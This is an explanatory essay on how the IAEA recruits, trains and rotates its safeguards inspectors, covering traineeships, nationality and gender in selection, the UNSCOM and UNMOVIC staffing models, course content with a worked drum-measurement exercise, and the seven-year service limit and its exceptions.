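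Countries with little nuclear industry have few mid-career specialists to offer, so the agency has run a traineeship for them since 1983. The IAEA's *Safeguards training* page describes a ten-month course for young graduates and junior professionals. According to the IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme*, the next course will begin on 1 February 2027 and last only about eight months, with up to nine places.

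Trainees need a degree in science or engineering and a nomination from their government. Two years of related work or graduate study are desirable. The agency prefers candidates from countries with few nationals on its staff, or with no nuclear fuel cycle, a limited one or an expanding one. It pays their air fare and a stipend of roughly €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 in each later month, or about €17,000 in all. It asks them not to bring their families.

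The traineeship does not guarantee a job, and both the trainee and the nominating government must acknowledge this in writing. Afterwards trainees can compete with other applicants for vacancies. A trainee who arrives with two years' experience will leave with less than three, so most would have to work elsewhere for a few years to reach the minimum experience for a P3 inspector. Many will presumably work for their own country's nuclear authority, which suits the programme's other purpose of supplying qualified people to national organisations. The programme has at most nine places a year, so it can widen the range of nationalities among applicants but can't supply most of the inspectors.

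### How nationality and gender enter selection

The Statute puts merit first, but the agency gives special attention to applicants from developing countries and from states with few or no nationals on its staff. Senior managers monitor individual appointments to see that this happens.

People from 173 of the IAEA's 180 member states applied for jobs there in the two years to June 2025. Candidates from developing countries submitted 53.8 per cent of the applications for Professional posts and received 46.3 per cent of the appointments. Both figures are well above the 34.9 per cent of existing staff who come from developing countries, so that share is rising. But about 90 per cent of all applications from developing countries came from only 44 of them.

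Nationality seems to count most near the end of the process. The IAEA received 8,157 applications from nationals of unrepresented and under-represented states, and recruiters recommended 131 of these applicants for posts. It offered jobs to 54 of those recommended (41.2 per cent), compared with 23 of 109 (21.1 per cent) in the previous two years. The number of offers more than doubled even though recruiters recommended a slightly smaller fraction of these applicants than before. A stronger preference for these nationals in the final choice would produce this pattern, but we can't be sure that this is the cause without the same figures for other nationalities.

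The preference for developing countries partly conflicts with the agency's other measure, each region's share of the budget. By that measure, the Far East and North America are underrepresented on the staff. Austria, where the agency has its headquarters, has 62 nationals in regular Professional posts, while Japan, one of the largest contributors, has 21.

However, the budget measure can't be strictly proportional to contributions. North Americans hold 11 per cent of the posts, or about 125, and filling their shortfall of 31 would bring them to just under 14 per cent. The United States alone paid about 25 per cent of the regular budget in 2008. Pepper and colleagues report that the US government then considered 14 to 16 per cent of the posts a fair share, while the IAEA's secretariat had settled internally on 12 per cent. Below that level American candidates got some preference, and above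 it they could be at a disadvantage. The 2025 shortfall suggests that the IAEA still has a similar target, below the budget share.

A candidate's chances can also depend on the nationalities of the people already in a unit. If an American already worked there, the agency was less likely to add another. This makes sense for an international inspectorate, since a unit full of one country's nationals would attract suspicion, but it puts some applicants at a disadvantage.

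The agency has also aimed to employ equal numbers of women and men. It reached parity ahead of schedule, and women now make up 51.3 per cent of its Professional and higher staff, counting temporary and externally funded posts. Of the 175 people it appointed to regular posts between 2023 and 2025, 148 were women. Unless far more qualified women than men applied, gender must have been a major factor in those appointments. These figures cover the whole agency, so it is unclear how far they apply to inspectors. In 2008 the Department of Safeguards had 371 men and 73 women in Professional posts.

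Whether such preferences reduce the agency's competence depends on how many good candidates it has. If several well-qualified people compete for each post, it can choose among them by nationality or gender and lose little. In the years when only about 11 applicants were well qualified and inspector posts stayed empty, rejecting one of them because of nationality would have been a serious loss.

### Governments that push their own nationals

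Governments also try to place their own citizens in the IAEA. The declared aim of the American effort was to place enough well-qualified US citizens in key safeguards posts, as a matter of non-proliferation policy. In a 2009 conference paper, Pepper, Rosenthal and colleagues recommend identifying the posts in the Department of Safeguards that matter to US interests, working out when they will fall vacant, and keeping a "ready list" of people who could fill them over the next twenty years. They also propose collecting the questions the IAEA has asked in interviews, passing them to later candidates, and letting people practise by video. Other governments presumably do similar things but publish less about them.

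Inspectors who owe their jobs to such a campaign might serve the government that ran it, although the agency does ask for this help. The agency says in its staffing report that it relies on member states to find suitable candidates, and it went on recruitment missions to 15 of them in the two years to June 2025. Because money is short, it makes most of these trips at the invitation and expense of the host state. Only five of the 15 states were under-represented.

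The IAEA also kept control of its hiring criteria. Some participants at Brookhaven wanted to work with the agency to broaden its job descriptions so that more Americans would qualify. The IAEA's representatives opposed this, saying that member states should not help write vacancy notices.

The results suggest that lobbying has limits and that a government cannot simply place its people. The United States has had a dedicated recruitment office for decades and pays more than any other country, yet North America was still short of its target in 2025. Help with applications probably harms fairness more than independence, because a well-qualified engineer from a country with no such office has to prepare for the interview alone. The ready list is harder to defend, because the government first decides which posts it wants its nationals to hold and then looks for candidates.

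### Loyalty to a former employer

An inspector who spent ten years at a national laboratory and hopes to return has a reason to stay on good terms with it. All IAEA staff have a duty to refuse government instructions, but the duty doesn't remove this incentive, because an inspector can guess what a future employer would like without being told.

The inspection process gives some protection against biased findings. Inspectors work in teams, laboratories analyse their coded samples, and an evaluation group compares their reports with other evidence, so one person would have trouble steering the conclusion about a country. These checks protect much less against leaks, because a single inspector can pass on what they have seen.

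Measures that make recruitment easier can also strengthen inspectors' ties to institutions at home. The Brookhaven participants wanted laboratories to grant leave of absence and an IAEA posting to count as a step towards senior jobs in the US government. Both measures would bring in better candidates, but more inspectors would arrive in Vienna with their next job at home already in mind. An agency that refused everyone with such plans would lose many of its best applicants, so the practical choice is who employs and pays inspectors while they serve.

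The UN staffed its weapons inspections in Iraq in two ways. In 1991 the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The IAEA could draw on its own staff, but UNSCOM had none and turned to governments. In a United Nations oral history, UNSCOM's spokesman Ewen Buchanan recalled that governments provided and financed the professional staff, and that UN funds paid only for support staff. Governments also supplied equipment, including protective suits from France, computers from Britain and helicopters from Germany.

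Borrowing people was fast, and it brought in rare skills. UNSCOM had its first inspection team in Iraq within two months. It later supervised the destruction of large numbers of chemical weapons and found the evidence that pushed Iraq to reveal parts of its biological weapons programme. Few people outside the armed forces and weapons laboratories of a handful of countries would have known what to look for.

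But the arrangement damaged UNSCOM's reputation. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the body that replaced it, describes a strong perception that UNSCOM was under the influence of the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain. Iraq accused UNSCOM of gathering intelligence and for a time banned its American inspectors. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and so had good reason to discredit the inspectors, but later reports that the United States had eavesdropped through UNSCOM made the accusation much harder to dismiss.

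In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. An expert panel had advised the UN to recruit inspectors as international civil servants. The Arms Control Association describes the change to UN employment as partly an attempt to keep national intelligence agents out of inspection teams. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the Iraq war, the panel also wanted information to flow "one-way only" between the inspectorate and intelligence services.

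Under the new rules in UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), most staff would be UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC would train additional specialists, keep them on a roster and give them UN contracts when it called them up. It could use cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Iraq's oil exports funded all this, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, so the commission didn't depend on gifts from the governments that had sponsored its predecessor.

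Blix's representative told South Africa's Mail & Guardian that governments still provided about half of UNMOVIC's staff, and that UNMOVIC had recruited the rest through advertisements. Americans made up about 10 per cent of the team. Britain's Independent reported that the staff came from 44 countries, compared with about 12 before. UNMOVIC thus accepted candidates from governments but did not let those governments remain their employers. The IAEA fills its regular inspector posts the same way.

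The change left UNMOVIC with less experience. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*, Blix expected to rehire some of them to preserve institutional memory but required complete allegiance to the UN. When inspections resumed in November 2002, The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* pointed out that UNSCOM's borrowed staff had come mainly from the countries with the most expertise in these weapons.

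UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003, too short a time to show whether its inspectors would have found more or less than UNSCOM's. Its own judgement that inspection requires complete independence comes from people defending their model. The evidence from UNSCOM is stronger, because it shows that a technically successful inspectorate can still lose its credibility over who pays its staff. UNMOVIC's remedy also required more training, since many of its recruits were scientific specialists who had never looked for a hidden weapon.

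## How new inspectors are trained

Like UNMOVIC's scientists, most people who join the IAEA as inspectors have never had to check somebody else's nuclear plant. An engineer who has run a reactor for ten years knows what every pump does, can normally trust the logbook, and can open any door or repeat a doubtful measurement next week. An inspector has a few hours on site to find out whether the logbook is true, needs the operator's staff to move anything heavy, and may go only where the safeguards agreement allows. Even recruits from a state's nuclear accounting office are used to answering an inspector's questions rather than thinking of them.

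The class of 2010 had 13 recruits. One was an Indonesian engineer with 20 years at the country's atomic energy agency. The engineer told the IAEA that the course had covered "issues that I never knew before", including the law and how inspectors carry out a verification. Another recruit had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and a third for Mexico's nuclear safety and safeguards commission.

Recruits also have different gaps in their experience, depending on their background. A physicist may never have audited a ledger, and an accountant may never have seen a fuel assembly. According to the IAEA, about 7 per cent of inspectors in 2001 came from fields such as accounting and economics.

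### The introductory course

The Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards has ten modules and lasts six months, and trainees must be available throughout. Its first aim is to bring everyone to the same level of knowledge about the nuclear fuel cycle and what the agency has promised to do.

Trainees need to know the law because an inspector's powers differ from country to country. *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011), one of the early modules at a school for nuclear managers, covers visits under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of these visits, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection, and the state may limit what they see to protect sensitive information. An inspector who doesn't know the rules may demand to enter a room without the right to do so, which gives the operator a good reason to refuse, or may accept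 a refusal that breaks the agreement.

Next comes accounting. Operators divide a plant into areas, each with its own account, and measure material at fixed points as it enters, leaves or sits in storage. Trainees learn to audit these accounts and to judge how much a discrepancy matters. For this the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It also sets a target time for detecting a loss, which depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Zahradnik's module gives these values:

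| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

The target times help determine how often inspectors visit. They can vary by country, and where the agency combines its ordinary powers with those of the Additional Protocol, it can allow 12 months for spent fuel.

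Inspectors can't open every container, so trainees learn non-destructive assay, which means measuring nuclear material without altering it. Uranium-235, the uranium isotope used in bombs, gives off gamma rays at a characteristic energy. In a thick enough piece of uranium, that signal gets stronger as enrichment rises. But a steel drum absorbs some of the rays, so a trainee who enters the wrong wall thickness will get the wrong enrichment even if the detector works properly. Other instruments count neutrons, which helps measure plutonium. Inspectors take samples for chemical analysis when they need a more exact measurement.

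Trainees also learn to use seals and cameras and to take dust samples. In 2001 sampling had its own course. Inspectors learned how to plan the work and which materials to use, then practised swiping surfaces under real or simulated conditions.

To learn design checks, trainees start with a questionnaire in which the operator describes the plant. Inspectors examine the answers, visit the plant to see whether it matches them, and work out how someone could remove material unnoticed. The agency then decides where to measure and where to put seals and cameras. Inspectors need to be able to read plant drawings so that they can spot and ask about details such as an unexplained pipe, even though it may be harmless.

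The basic curriculum also covers radiation protection. For other hazards, Canada's support programme has provided a course on preventing falls, and by 2025 the agency was asking governments to help design a general module on industrial safety. Trainees document everything in practice inspections as they would in real ones, because inspectors need to write reports that colleagues can use years later.

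### A worked exercise

A simplified exercise with invented numbers shows how accounting and measurement fit together. A fuel plant declares 200 drums of uranium powder. Each drum should hold 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which contains 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235, so the whole store should contain 160 kilograms of uranium-235, a little more than two significant quantities.

The trainee starts with the accounting records. There were 180 drums at the last inspection, 60 have arrived since and 40 have left, so there should be 200. The trainee counts 200 drums, and all the labels match the list.

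Counting the drums can't show what is inside them, so the trainee picks 26 at random, weighs them and measures the enrichment of their contents. This is more than enough to catch a crude theft. Someone would have to empty 94 of the 200 drums to get a full significant quantity, and a random sample of five would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 94.

Suppose the random error in measuring a single drum is typically 0.04 kilograms of uranium-235, and the trainee must look into any difference more than three times that size. Random error alone would produce such a difference about once in 370 measurements.

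| Measurement | Declared (kg) | Measured (kg) | Difference (kg) | Expected error (kg) | Difference divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum 7 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| Drum 112 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Average of the 25 drums other than 112 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 3.75 |

Drum 7 is fine, but drum 112 isn't. Its weight is right, but the detector shows an enrichment of 3 per cent instead of 4, which would give exactly 0.6 kilograms. The trainee shouldn't accuse anyone yet, because somebody may have put the wrong label on the drum. The trainee measures it again, looks for a missing 4 per cent drum elsewhere in the records, and sends a sample to the laboratory.

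The average over the 25 drums is harder to interpret. Random errors partly cancel out, so the expected error shrinks to a fifth, or 0.008 kilograms, and a shortfall too small to notice in any one drum now looks significant. But if the detector's calibration could be off by 2 per cent, or 0.016 kilograms per drum, that error is the same in every reading and taking more readings doesn't reduce it. Together the two errors come to about 0.018 kilograms (the square root of 0.008² + 0.016²). The shortfall is only 1.7 times that, which isn't enough for the trainee to say that anything is missing.

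The sensible next step is to test the detector on a sample of known enrichment. If the shortfall is real, it amounts to about 6 kilograms across the store, or 8 per cent of a significant quantity. One loss of that size is not an emergency, but the same loss every year would add up to a significant quantity in about 13 years, so inspectors need to notice when small differences are repeatedly in the same direction.

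### Practice inspections and tests

After classroom training, trainees practise all of this at a working plant in the Comprehensive Inspection Exercise. They get an overview of a reactor and its accounting system, audit the records, check fresh and spent fuel, and inspect the seals and cameras. The Czech Republic's support programme has hosted the exercise at the Dukovany nuclear power plant, where trainees also discussed their next steps with the state's nuclear authority. The IAEA held three such exercises in the year to June 2025.

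The trainees of 2010 took written and oral tests. In one multiple-choice question, they had to pick the correct statements about the Additional Protocol, and the examiner went through the answers with the class. The pass mark and the number who fail don't seem to be public. A written test is a reasonable way to check whether trainees know the law, but the practice inspection is a better test of whether they would notice an odd pipe or stay polite when an operator is stalling.

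The introductory course has become much longer. It took ten weeks in 2001, followed by a separate reactor exercise, about three months in 2010, including the exercise, and six months by 2025. Some of the increase could come from moving later courses forward, since the recruits of 2001 learned some subjects only after they had started inspecting. But the job has also grown, and recruits now have more to learn before they are useful.

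New inspectors then go into the field with experienced ones. In 2001, they had to return within a year or two for further courses on measurement and on more complicated plants. If that schedule still holds, inspectors may be well into the third year of a seven-year stay before they can handle the hardest sites.

### Courses that need real nuclear material

Inspectors have to practise on real uranium, plutonium and spent fuel, because a detector behaves differently on a desk than in a crowded store, where radiation from the next container affects the reading. Little of this material can be provided in a Vienna office building. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA ran 47 different courses for safeguards staff in 78 sessions, 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities in member states.

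The 2001 curriculum included a course in non-destructive assay at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American weapons laboratory, which has the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that such a course needs. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has helped to organise a specialised master's course in nuclear safeguards with the Politecnico di Milano and a network of European universities, and the IAEA contributes lectures and workshops. The master's course is for people who may later apply to the IAEA or work for a national authority, so it can reduce how much a recruit has left to learn but doesn't replace the inspectors' own course.

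Governments bear much of the cost of training outside Vienna by lending their plants and staff. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a list of work for which the Department of Safeguards wanted outside help, says that more than 25 courses needed access to a facility. The department aimed to secure facilities for ten high-priority courses a year for the next five years. It also asked for money, travel funds and cost-free experts, including a specialist in course design. By mid-2025 it had more than 60 training projects under way with national support programmes.

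This saves the agency a lot of money, but it makes inspector training depend on the goodwill of the countries being inspected. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many plants stopped admitting trainees. The department moved some teaching online and thought parts of it had improved, but it still considered practice inside plants indispensable. A state could do similar damage if it stopped hosting a course. The risk seems tolerable while several states host courses at each kind of plant, but the world has few enrichment and reprocessing plants, and they are among the most secretive.

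The IAEA doesn't appear to publish the cost of the introductory course. At the P3 starting rate of about $107,000 a year, six months' pay comes to about $53,000 per trainee, or nearly $590,000 for a class of 11, before counting instructors, travel and equipment. In 2022 the agency put the yearly cost of its traineeship for young people from countries with little nuclear industry at about €550,000, and asked member states to cover €350,000 of that. With nine participants, as in 2021, the full cost comes to around €61,000 each.

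The classes seem too small to maintain a corps of 275 inspectors. Eleven inspectors finished the introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another 11 had started in March. At 11 a year, training 275 inspectors would take 25 years. Perhaps many inspectors stay far longer than seven years, or the agency fills many posts with former inspectors and others who don't need the full course. Recent classes may also be unusually small because the agency has delayed hiring to save money.

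### What changed after Iraq

In *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, Findlay (2021) writes that early inspectors received little training, that their governments in effect nominated them with little regard for their ability to investigate, and that their reports to headquarters were unsystematic and badly filed. The Department of Safeguards did not set up a training section until 1980.

Even well-trained inspectors would have struggled to find Iraq's weapons programme, because they had learned not to look for secret programmes. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the department, recalled that states negotiating in 1970 had treated the search for secret plants as "out of the question". Later recruits assumed that their task was to check what a state had declared. Findlay thinks this suited many of the engineers among them, who preferred measuring material to speculating about what they couldn't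 see.

Newcomers who found it strange that inspectors checked only declared material soon learned to stop asking about it. Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, once told his boss that he didn't understand the practice, since nobody would steal from declared material. His boss patted him on the head and told him "eventually you'll get to understand what this is all about".

The introductory course later used Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, as a lesson. One map in Zahradnik's module marks the two reactors and the fuel laboratory that Iraq had declared there before 1991. A second map shows more than a dozen secret activities at the same site, including several methods of enriching uranium, the separation of plutonium and theoretical work on weapons. Inspectors could have accounted for all the material in the declared buildings and still missed these activities.

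From the mid-1990s the agency added an "enhanced" curriculum to teach inspectors to look for what was missing from a declaration. The curriculum began with a week of lectures and discussion on the new system. A course on signs of proliferation then taught them what secret work might look like, and another showed them how to check the design of research reactors for possible misuse.

The most unusual addition was a course in observation. Inspectors practised looking at buildings and equipment, remembering what they had seen and working out whether it fitted the state's declaration. This is hard because an inspector can't always take photographs and may walk through a room only once. According to Zahradnik's module, visual observation "challenges your professional competence", since the inspector has to understand an industrial process well enough to notice equipment that doesn't belong in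 it.

Around the same time, the training section adopted a method that nuclear power plants used for their own staff. The section first lists what a person must be able to do in the job, then designs courses to teach it, and finally tests whether the courses worked. Before that, it tended to start from the curriculum. The change matters because the old inspectors knew enough about nuclear material, but nobody had made finding out what a state hadn't told the IAEA one of the skills their job required.

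Better training was one part of the response to Iraq, along with the wider access that the Additional Protocol gave inspectors. VCDNP (2023), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, reported that Findlay's book on the subject found improvements in both training and the way the agency questions inspectors when they return. This questioning matters because training inspectors to notice strange things is of little use if nobody at headquarters asks what they saw.

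### Training for experienced inspectors

Some of the most difficult later training is for plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a reactor, but a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to recover its plutonium, which leaves nothing to count for much of the process. If such a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an overall measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. More careful measurement helps, but inspectors also have to follow the process closely enough to see when material goes somewhere it shouldn't.

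Inspectors also need specialist knowledge for enrichment plants. The IAEA's January 2026 strategy paper lists expertise in centrifuge plants and in measuring spent fuel inside facilities among the skills the agency wants to strengthen. A course can teach how a centrifuge plant works in general, but it can't teach what the inspectors Iran removed in 2023 knew about particular halls.

Inspectors need separate training for visits under the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA calls complementary access. These visits can take them to a mine, a factory or a research building with no nuclear material in it. There may be no ledger to audit, so the inspector has to decide quickly what to look at, whom to ask and where to swipe for dust. By 2001 the IAEA had a course on preparing for, carrying out and reporting on these visits.

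Inspectors who help evaluate whole countries need skills closer to those of an intelligence analyst. In 2001 the main course for this was a four-day workshop on combining different kinds of information into a report on a state. Shorter courses covered satellite images, search software and information security. The agency now has far more information to combine. Xinhua reported that it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025.

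The American, British and Australian support programmes have helped teach structured methods of analysis, meant to stop a group from settling on the first explanation that fits. Judgement is harder to build a course around than a detector, though, and in 2022 the department was still working out a full curriculum for state evaluation, three decades after Iraq had shown why it was needed.

AI is the newest subject. The department has named 17 capabilities for which it most wants outside help. Among these, the only training need it files under "people and knowledge" is for staff to become more competent with information technology, including AI. In January 2025 it brought 30 outside specialists to Vienna for a workshop. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), reports that AI was already helping to review surveillance footage and sort publicly available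 information. Participants advised training staff in what the tools can do and how to check their output. They also concluded that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

That last point is partly a decision about who should be responsible, and it may last longer than any particular limit of the technology. The practical advice will go out of date sooner. AI systems have improved greatly since the workshop, and a course that teaches inspectors which mistakes to expect from last year's model could lead them to trust the new one for the wrong reasons.

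Inspectors also keep learning from each other. Someone who has visited a plant before can show a new colleague which areas are hard to inspect and how the staff behave, which classroom training in Vienna can't teach. But before 1991, new inspectors also learned from colleagues that undeclared plants were not their concern. Informal learning passes on bad habits as easily as good ones, so it works best alongside courses that someone reviews periodically.

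### Criticism and evidence

Some critics think training focuses too much on technical skill. In a 2019 study, Rockwood and colleagues recommended training inspectors in law and negotiation as well as practical safeguards, because inspectors are the agency's public face. This implies that some inspectors lacked legal knowledge or tact. Rockwood and colleagues also suggested teaching staff the history of safeguards.

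The recommendation seems sensible, because an inspector who can calmly explain which article of an agreement gives access to a room is more likely to get in than one who is vague or rude. But some disputes at a plant arise because the operator is confused about its duties, and others because the state wants less inspection. Training in tact will help much more with confused operators than with reluctant states.

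The IAEA doesn't seem to have replied publicly. It could have said that the subject wasn't new, since its 2001 curriculum already had courses on communication skills and on inspectors' responsibilities during complementary access. In 2025 the agency described its field courses as practice in preparing for, carrying out and reporting on inspections, and didn't mention negotiation. By then it had also introduced a new induction programme for people joining the department, but it didn't describe what they learn.

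It is hard to say how much this training improves inspections, because the published figures are mostly numbers of courses and participants. The agency does evaluate its courses, and the United States has paid for a junior officer to help with that work. In 2022 the department warned of possible gaps in its training records.

Results in the field don't show whether the training works either. Since 1991, inspectors have had better instruments and more access as well as better training, so nobody can credit a discovery to a particular course. A more direct test would be to hide known discrepancies in a practice plant and compare how many of them inspectors find before and after training. The agency already runs practice inspections where it could do this, but it hasn't published such results. Findlay wants outside management experts to study the whole safeguards workforce, including how the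 agency recruits and trains people and how its rotation policy affects them.

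## The seven-year limit on service and its exceptions

The IAEA says the maximum tour of service "shall normally be seven years", which leaves an inspector about six and a half years after the six-month introductory course. The limit applies only to Professional staff. The IAEA's General Service staff, who do support work, have no limit, according to *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), a proposal by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) to loosen its own, similar rules.

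The word "normally" allows for many exceptions. In October 2011, 39.5 per cent of the IAEA's Professional staff held long-term appointments, which let them stay past the seventh year, according to the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which reviews the management of UN organisations.

### From the first contract to the last

A seven-year stay consists of several contracts. Rockwood and colleagues describe a first contract of two or three years, followed by extensions of one or two years at a time if the person performs well. A typical sequence might be three years, then two, then two more. An inspector on that schedule needs an extension in the third year and another in the fifth, so a weak performer could leave well before the limit.

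In 2012, the normal tour was five years, and the agency could add up to two more as an exception. The maximum was seven years, as it is today, but the current wording no longer mentions five years.

The last contract in the sequence is a "final" one. Its holder knows the leaving date and may have little chance of promotion before then. This happened to one IAEA staff member, whose case reached the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The tribunal hears employment disputes from the IAEA and dozens of other international bodies. The account of the case in *ILOAT Update* (Fauth, 2009) is by the staff member's lawyer and may favour his side.

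The staff member, a P4 with two years left before the limit, applied to head a section at P5 in his own department. The agency did not interview him. When he asked why, it replied that other applicants were highly qualified, and that it had considered how long an appointee could hold the post before having to leave. But he knew that it had interviewed at least two colleagues who were also close to the limit.

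The agency told the tribunal that, for continuity, it did not consider applicants on one-year final contracts. The two colleagues had two-year contracts that were not final. The tribunal thought this difference irrelevant because all three would soon reach the limit. In February 2009 it awarded the staff member €5,000 for the loss of a valuable opportunity.

According to Fauth, the tribunal objected to the unequal treatment, not to the limit itself. The agency's argument also implies that winning a more senior post would not have started a new seven-year period, so an inspector who hopes for promotion has to get it fairly early.

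Departing staff should also pass on what they know. In 2012 the UN Joint Inspection Unit found that some key IAEA staff had left without preparing the information their successors needed, and it urged the agency to make sure departing officials briefed their colleagues.

### From permanent posts to a fixed limit

The Statute's rule to keep permanent staff to a minimum did not originally limit how long each person could serve. Under *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (IAEA, 1975), the Director General could offer permanent appointments, temporary ones, or fixed-term ones of up to five years. He could extend or renew a fixed-term appointment at his discretion, and the regulation set no maximum number of renewals. The regulation carries no amendment note, so it apparently dates from the text the Board approved in 1957.

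Under the same regulation, a fixed-term appointment never carried "any expectation of, or right to, extension, renewal or conversion" to another type. This was valuable to the agency because it could let a fixed-term contract expire without notice. To remove a permanent staff member after probation, it needed a reason such as abolition of the post, ill health or unsatisfactory work, and it had to give at least three months' notice and pay an indemnity.

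An engineer could therefore work in Vienna for many years on a series of short contracts, with no guarantee of another but no fixed limit on total service.

### When renewals create an expectation

In the 1990s some staff members appealed to the tribunal after the agency declined to extend their contracts, which stated that there was no expectation of extension. According to Rockwood and colleagues, the tribunal nevertheless found in several cases that regular extensions had created such an expectation after roughly seven years.

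The argument is that an employer's conduct can weaken the wording of its contract. If the agency writes "no expectation" into a contract and then extends it three or four times, the staff member has more and more reason to believe that good work will bring another extension. This doesn't create a right to a permanent job, but it makes it harder for the agency to let the contract lapse and give the end date as the only reason.

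The tribunal also reviews decisions not to renew a contract where no such expectation exists. It will overturn one if the organisation broke a rule of procedure, got the facts or the law wrong, overlooked an essential fact or abused its authority, among other grounds (Fauth, 2011, *Semi-Annual Review*). An organisation that wants to let someone go for poor performance must first warn them and give them time to improve. The International Criminal Court lost such a case to its former spokesperson. His supervisor had told him he would have some months to improve, but the court decided about six weeks later not to extend his contract. The tribunal awarded him €9,500 in damages.

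Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, formally introduced the seven-year limit in response to the appeals of the 1990s, according to a 2012 study by Findlay that Rockwood and colleagues cite. The limit has a fairly clear legal advantage, because people who have known since their first day that service normally ends after seven years can hardly claim they expected to stay longer. The agency also doesn't have to find fault with anyone's work to end a contract.

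Rockwood and colleagues also write that "no such formal rule exists", which seems to contradict Findlay. The Joint Inspection Unit found the limit in the agency's Staff Regulations and Staff Rules. Perhaps Rockwood and colleagues mean that no rule requires everyone to leave after seven years, since the Director General can make exceptions.

The agency's tenure policy came before the tribunal again in 2008. Fauth lists Judgment 2702 as an IAEA case on that subject, which the tribunal dismissed. The dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the judges approved of the policy, since they can also dismiss complaints on procedural grounds. In the same session, they dismissed a complaint against another organisation because the complainant had filed the original grievance too late.

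### Inspectors lose their exemption

The agency originally applied the limit to its scientific staff but, in practice, exempted safeguards inspectors. Rockwood and colleagues, who cite the tribunal's 1994 judgment in Jiang v. IAEA (No. 1312) on this point, say it did so because inspectors were expensive to recruit and train and the work depended on people with long institutional memory. In 2019, they reported that the agency had only begun applying the limit to inspectors in the previous decade.

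Inspectors who had joined under the exemption might have argued that they had a right to keep it. The tribunal protects serving staff from rule changes that alter a fundamental term that persuaded them to take the job or to stay. This test is hard to meet. When the International Olive Oil Council lowered its staff's retirement age from 65 to 60, the tribunal held, according to Fauth, that they had no lasting right to the higher age, partly because the age had been 60 when they joined. The staff still won their case because the council had not properly consulted its staff committee and a second advisory body. An exemption that existed only as a practice would probably have been harder to defend than a written retirement age.

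After the Department of Safeguards lost its exemption, some of its staff still stayed longer than seven years. The UN Joint Inspection Unit gives the share of long-term appointments in each part of the agency as of November 2011. The last column of the table shows approximate numbers calculated from those shares.

| Part of the IAEA | Professional staff | Share with long-term appointments | Approximate number |
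|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Safeguards | 419 | 54% | 226 |
| Department of Management and the Director General's offices | 349 | 29% | 101 |
| The four other departments | 145 | 18% | 26 |

Safeguards had less than half of the staff in the table but nearly two thirds of the long-term appointments. Some of the people with these appointments had presumably joined while the exemption still applied. The 54 per cent also includes analysts, technicians and managers, so the share among inspectors could have been higher or lower.

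Even so, the figure may help explain why the agency trains so few new inspectors. If all 275 left after exactly seven years, it would need about 39 recruits a year. If 54 per cent of them had long-term appointments, only about 126 would be in their first seven years, and 18 recruits a year would maintain that number. This is still more than the recent classes of 11, but much closer than 39.

There is no public sign that the agency has restored the exemption since 2019. The IAEA's 2025 vacancy notice for P3 inspectors made appointees subject to the rotation policy, though an individual inspector could still get a long-term appointment later. Rockwood and colleagues wanted the agency to identify posts that merit longer service, but it doesn't appear to have published such a list, or any count of the inspectors it has kept beyond seven years.

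### How the agency chooses who may stay

A long-term appointment lasts five years, and the Director General can extend it repeatedly until the holder reaches retirement age, which is 65 across the UN system. As of 2012, the Joint Advisory Panel on Professional Staff met twice a year to discuss the candidates, and the Director General then decided.

Staff Rule 3.03.1(C)(4) allowed such an appointment if the agency needed continuity in an essential function, or had another compelling reason. The rule listed three things to consider:

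- whether the particular post needs continuity
- whether the person's conduct and performance are of the highest excellence
- whether the person's technical expertise will stay useful for as long as they are likely to serve

That last consideration makes sense for a technical agency, because a specialist in an instrument that the department plans to retire may be excellent today but have little to do in ten years.

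The Director General approved about 20 to 25 people after each meeting, or 40 to 50 a year. That is a large share of those who could have been reaching the limit. In 2011 the agency had about 950 regular Professional staff, of whom roughly 575 had no long-term appointment. If those 575 had joined at an even rate and all served seven years, about 82 would have reached the limit each year. The UN Joint Inspection Unit calculated that fewer than 34 people left because of rotation in 2011, and even that number seems to include everyone who resigned. The 40 to 50 approvals would account for nearly all the rest of the 82.

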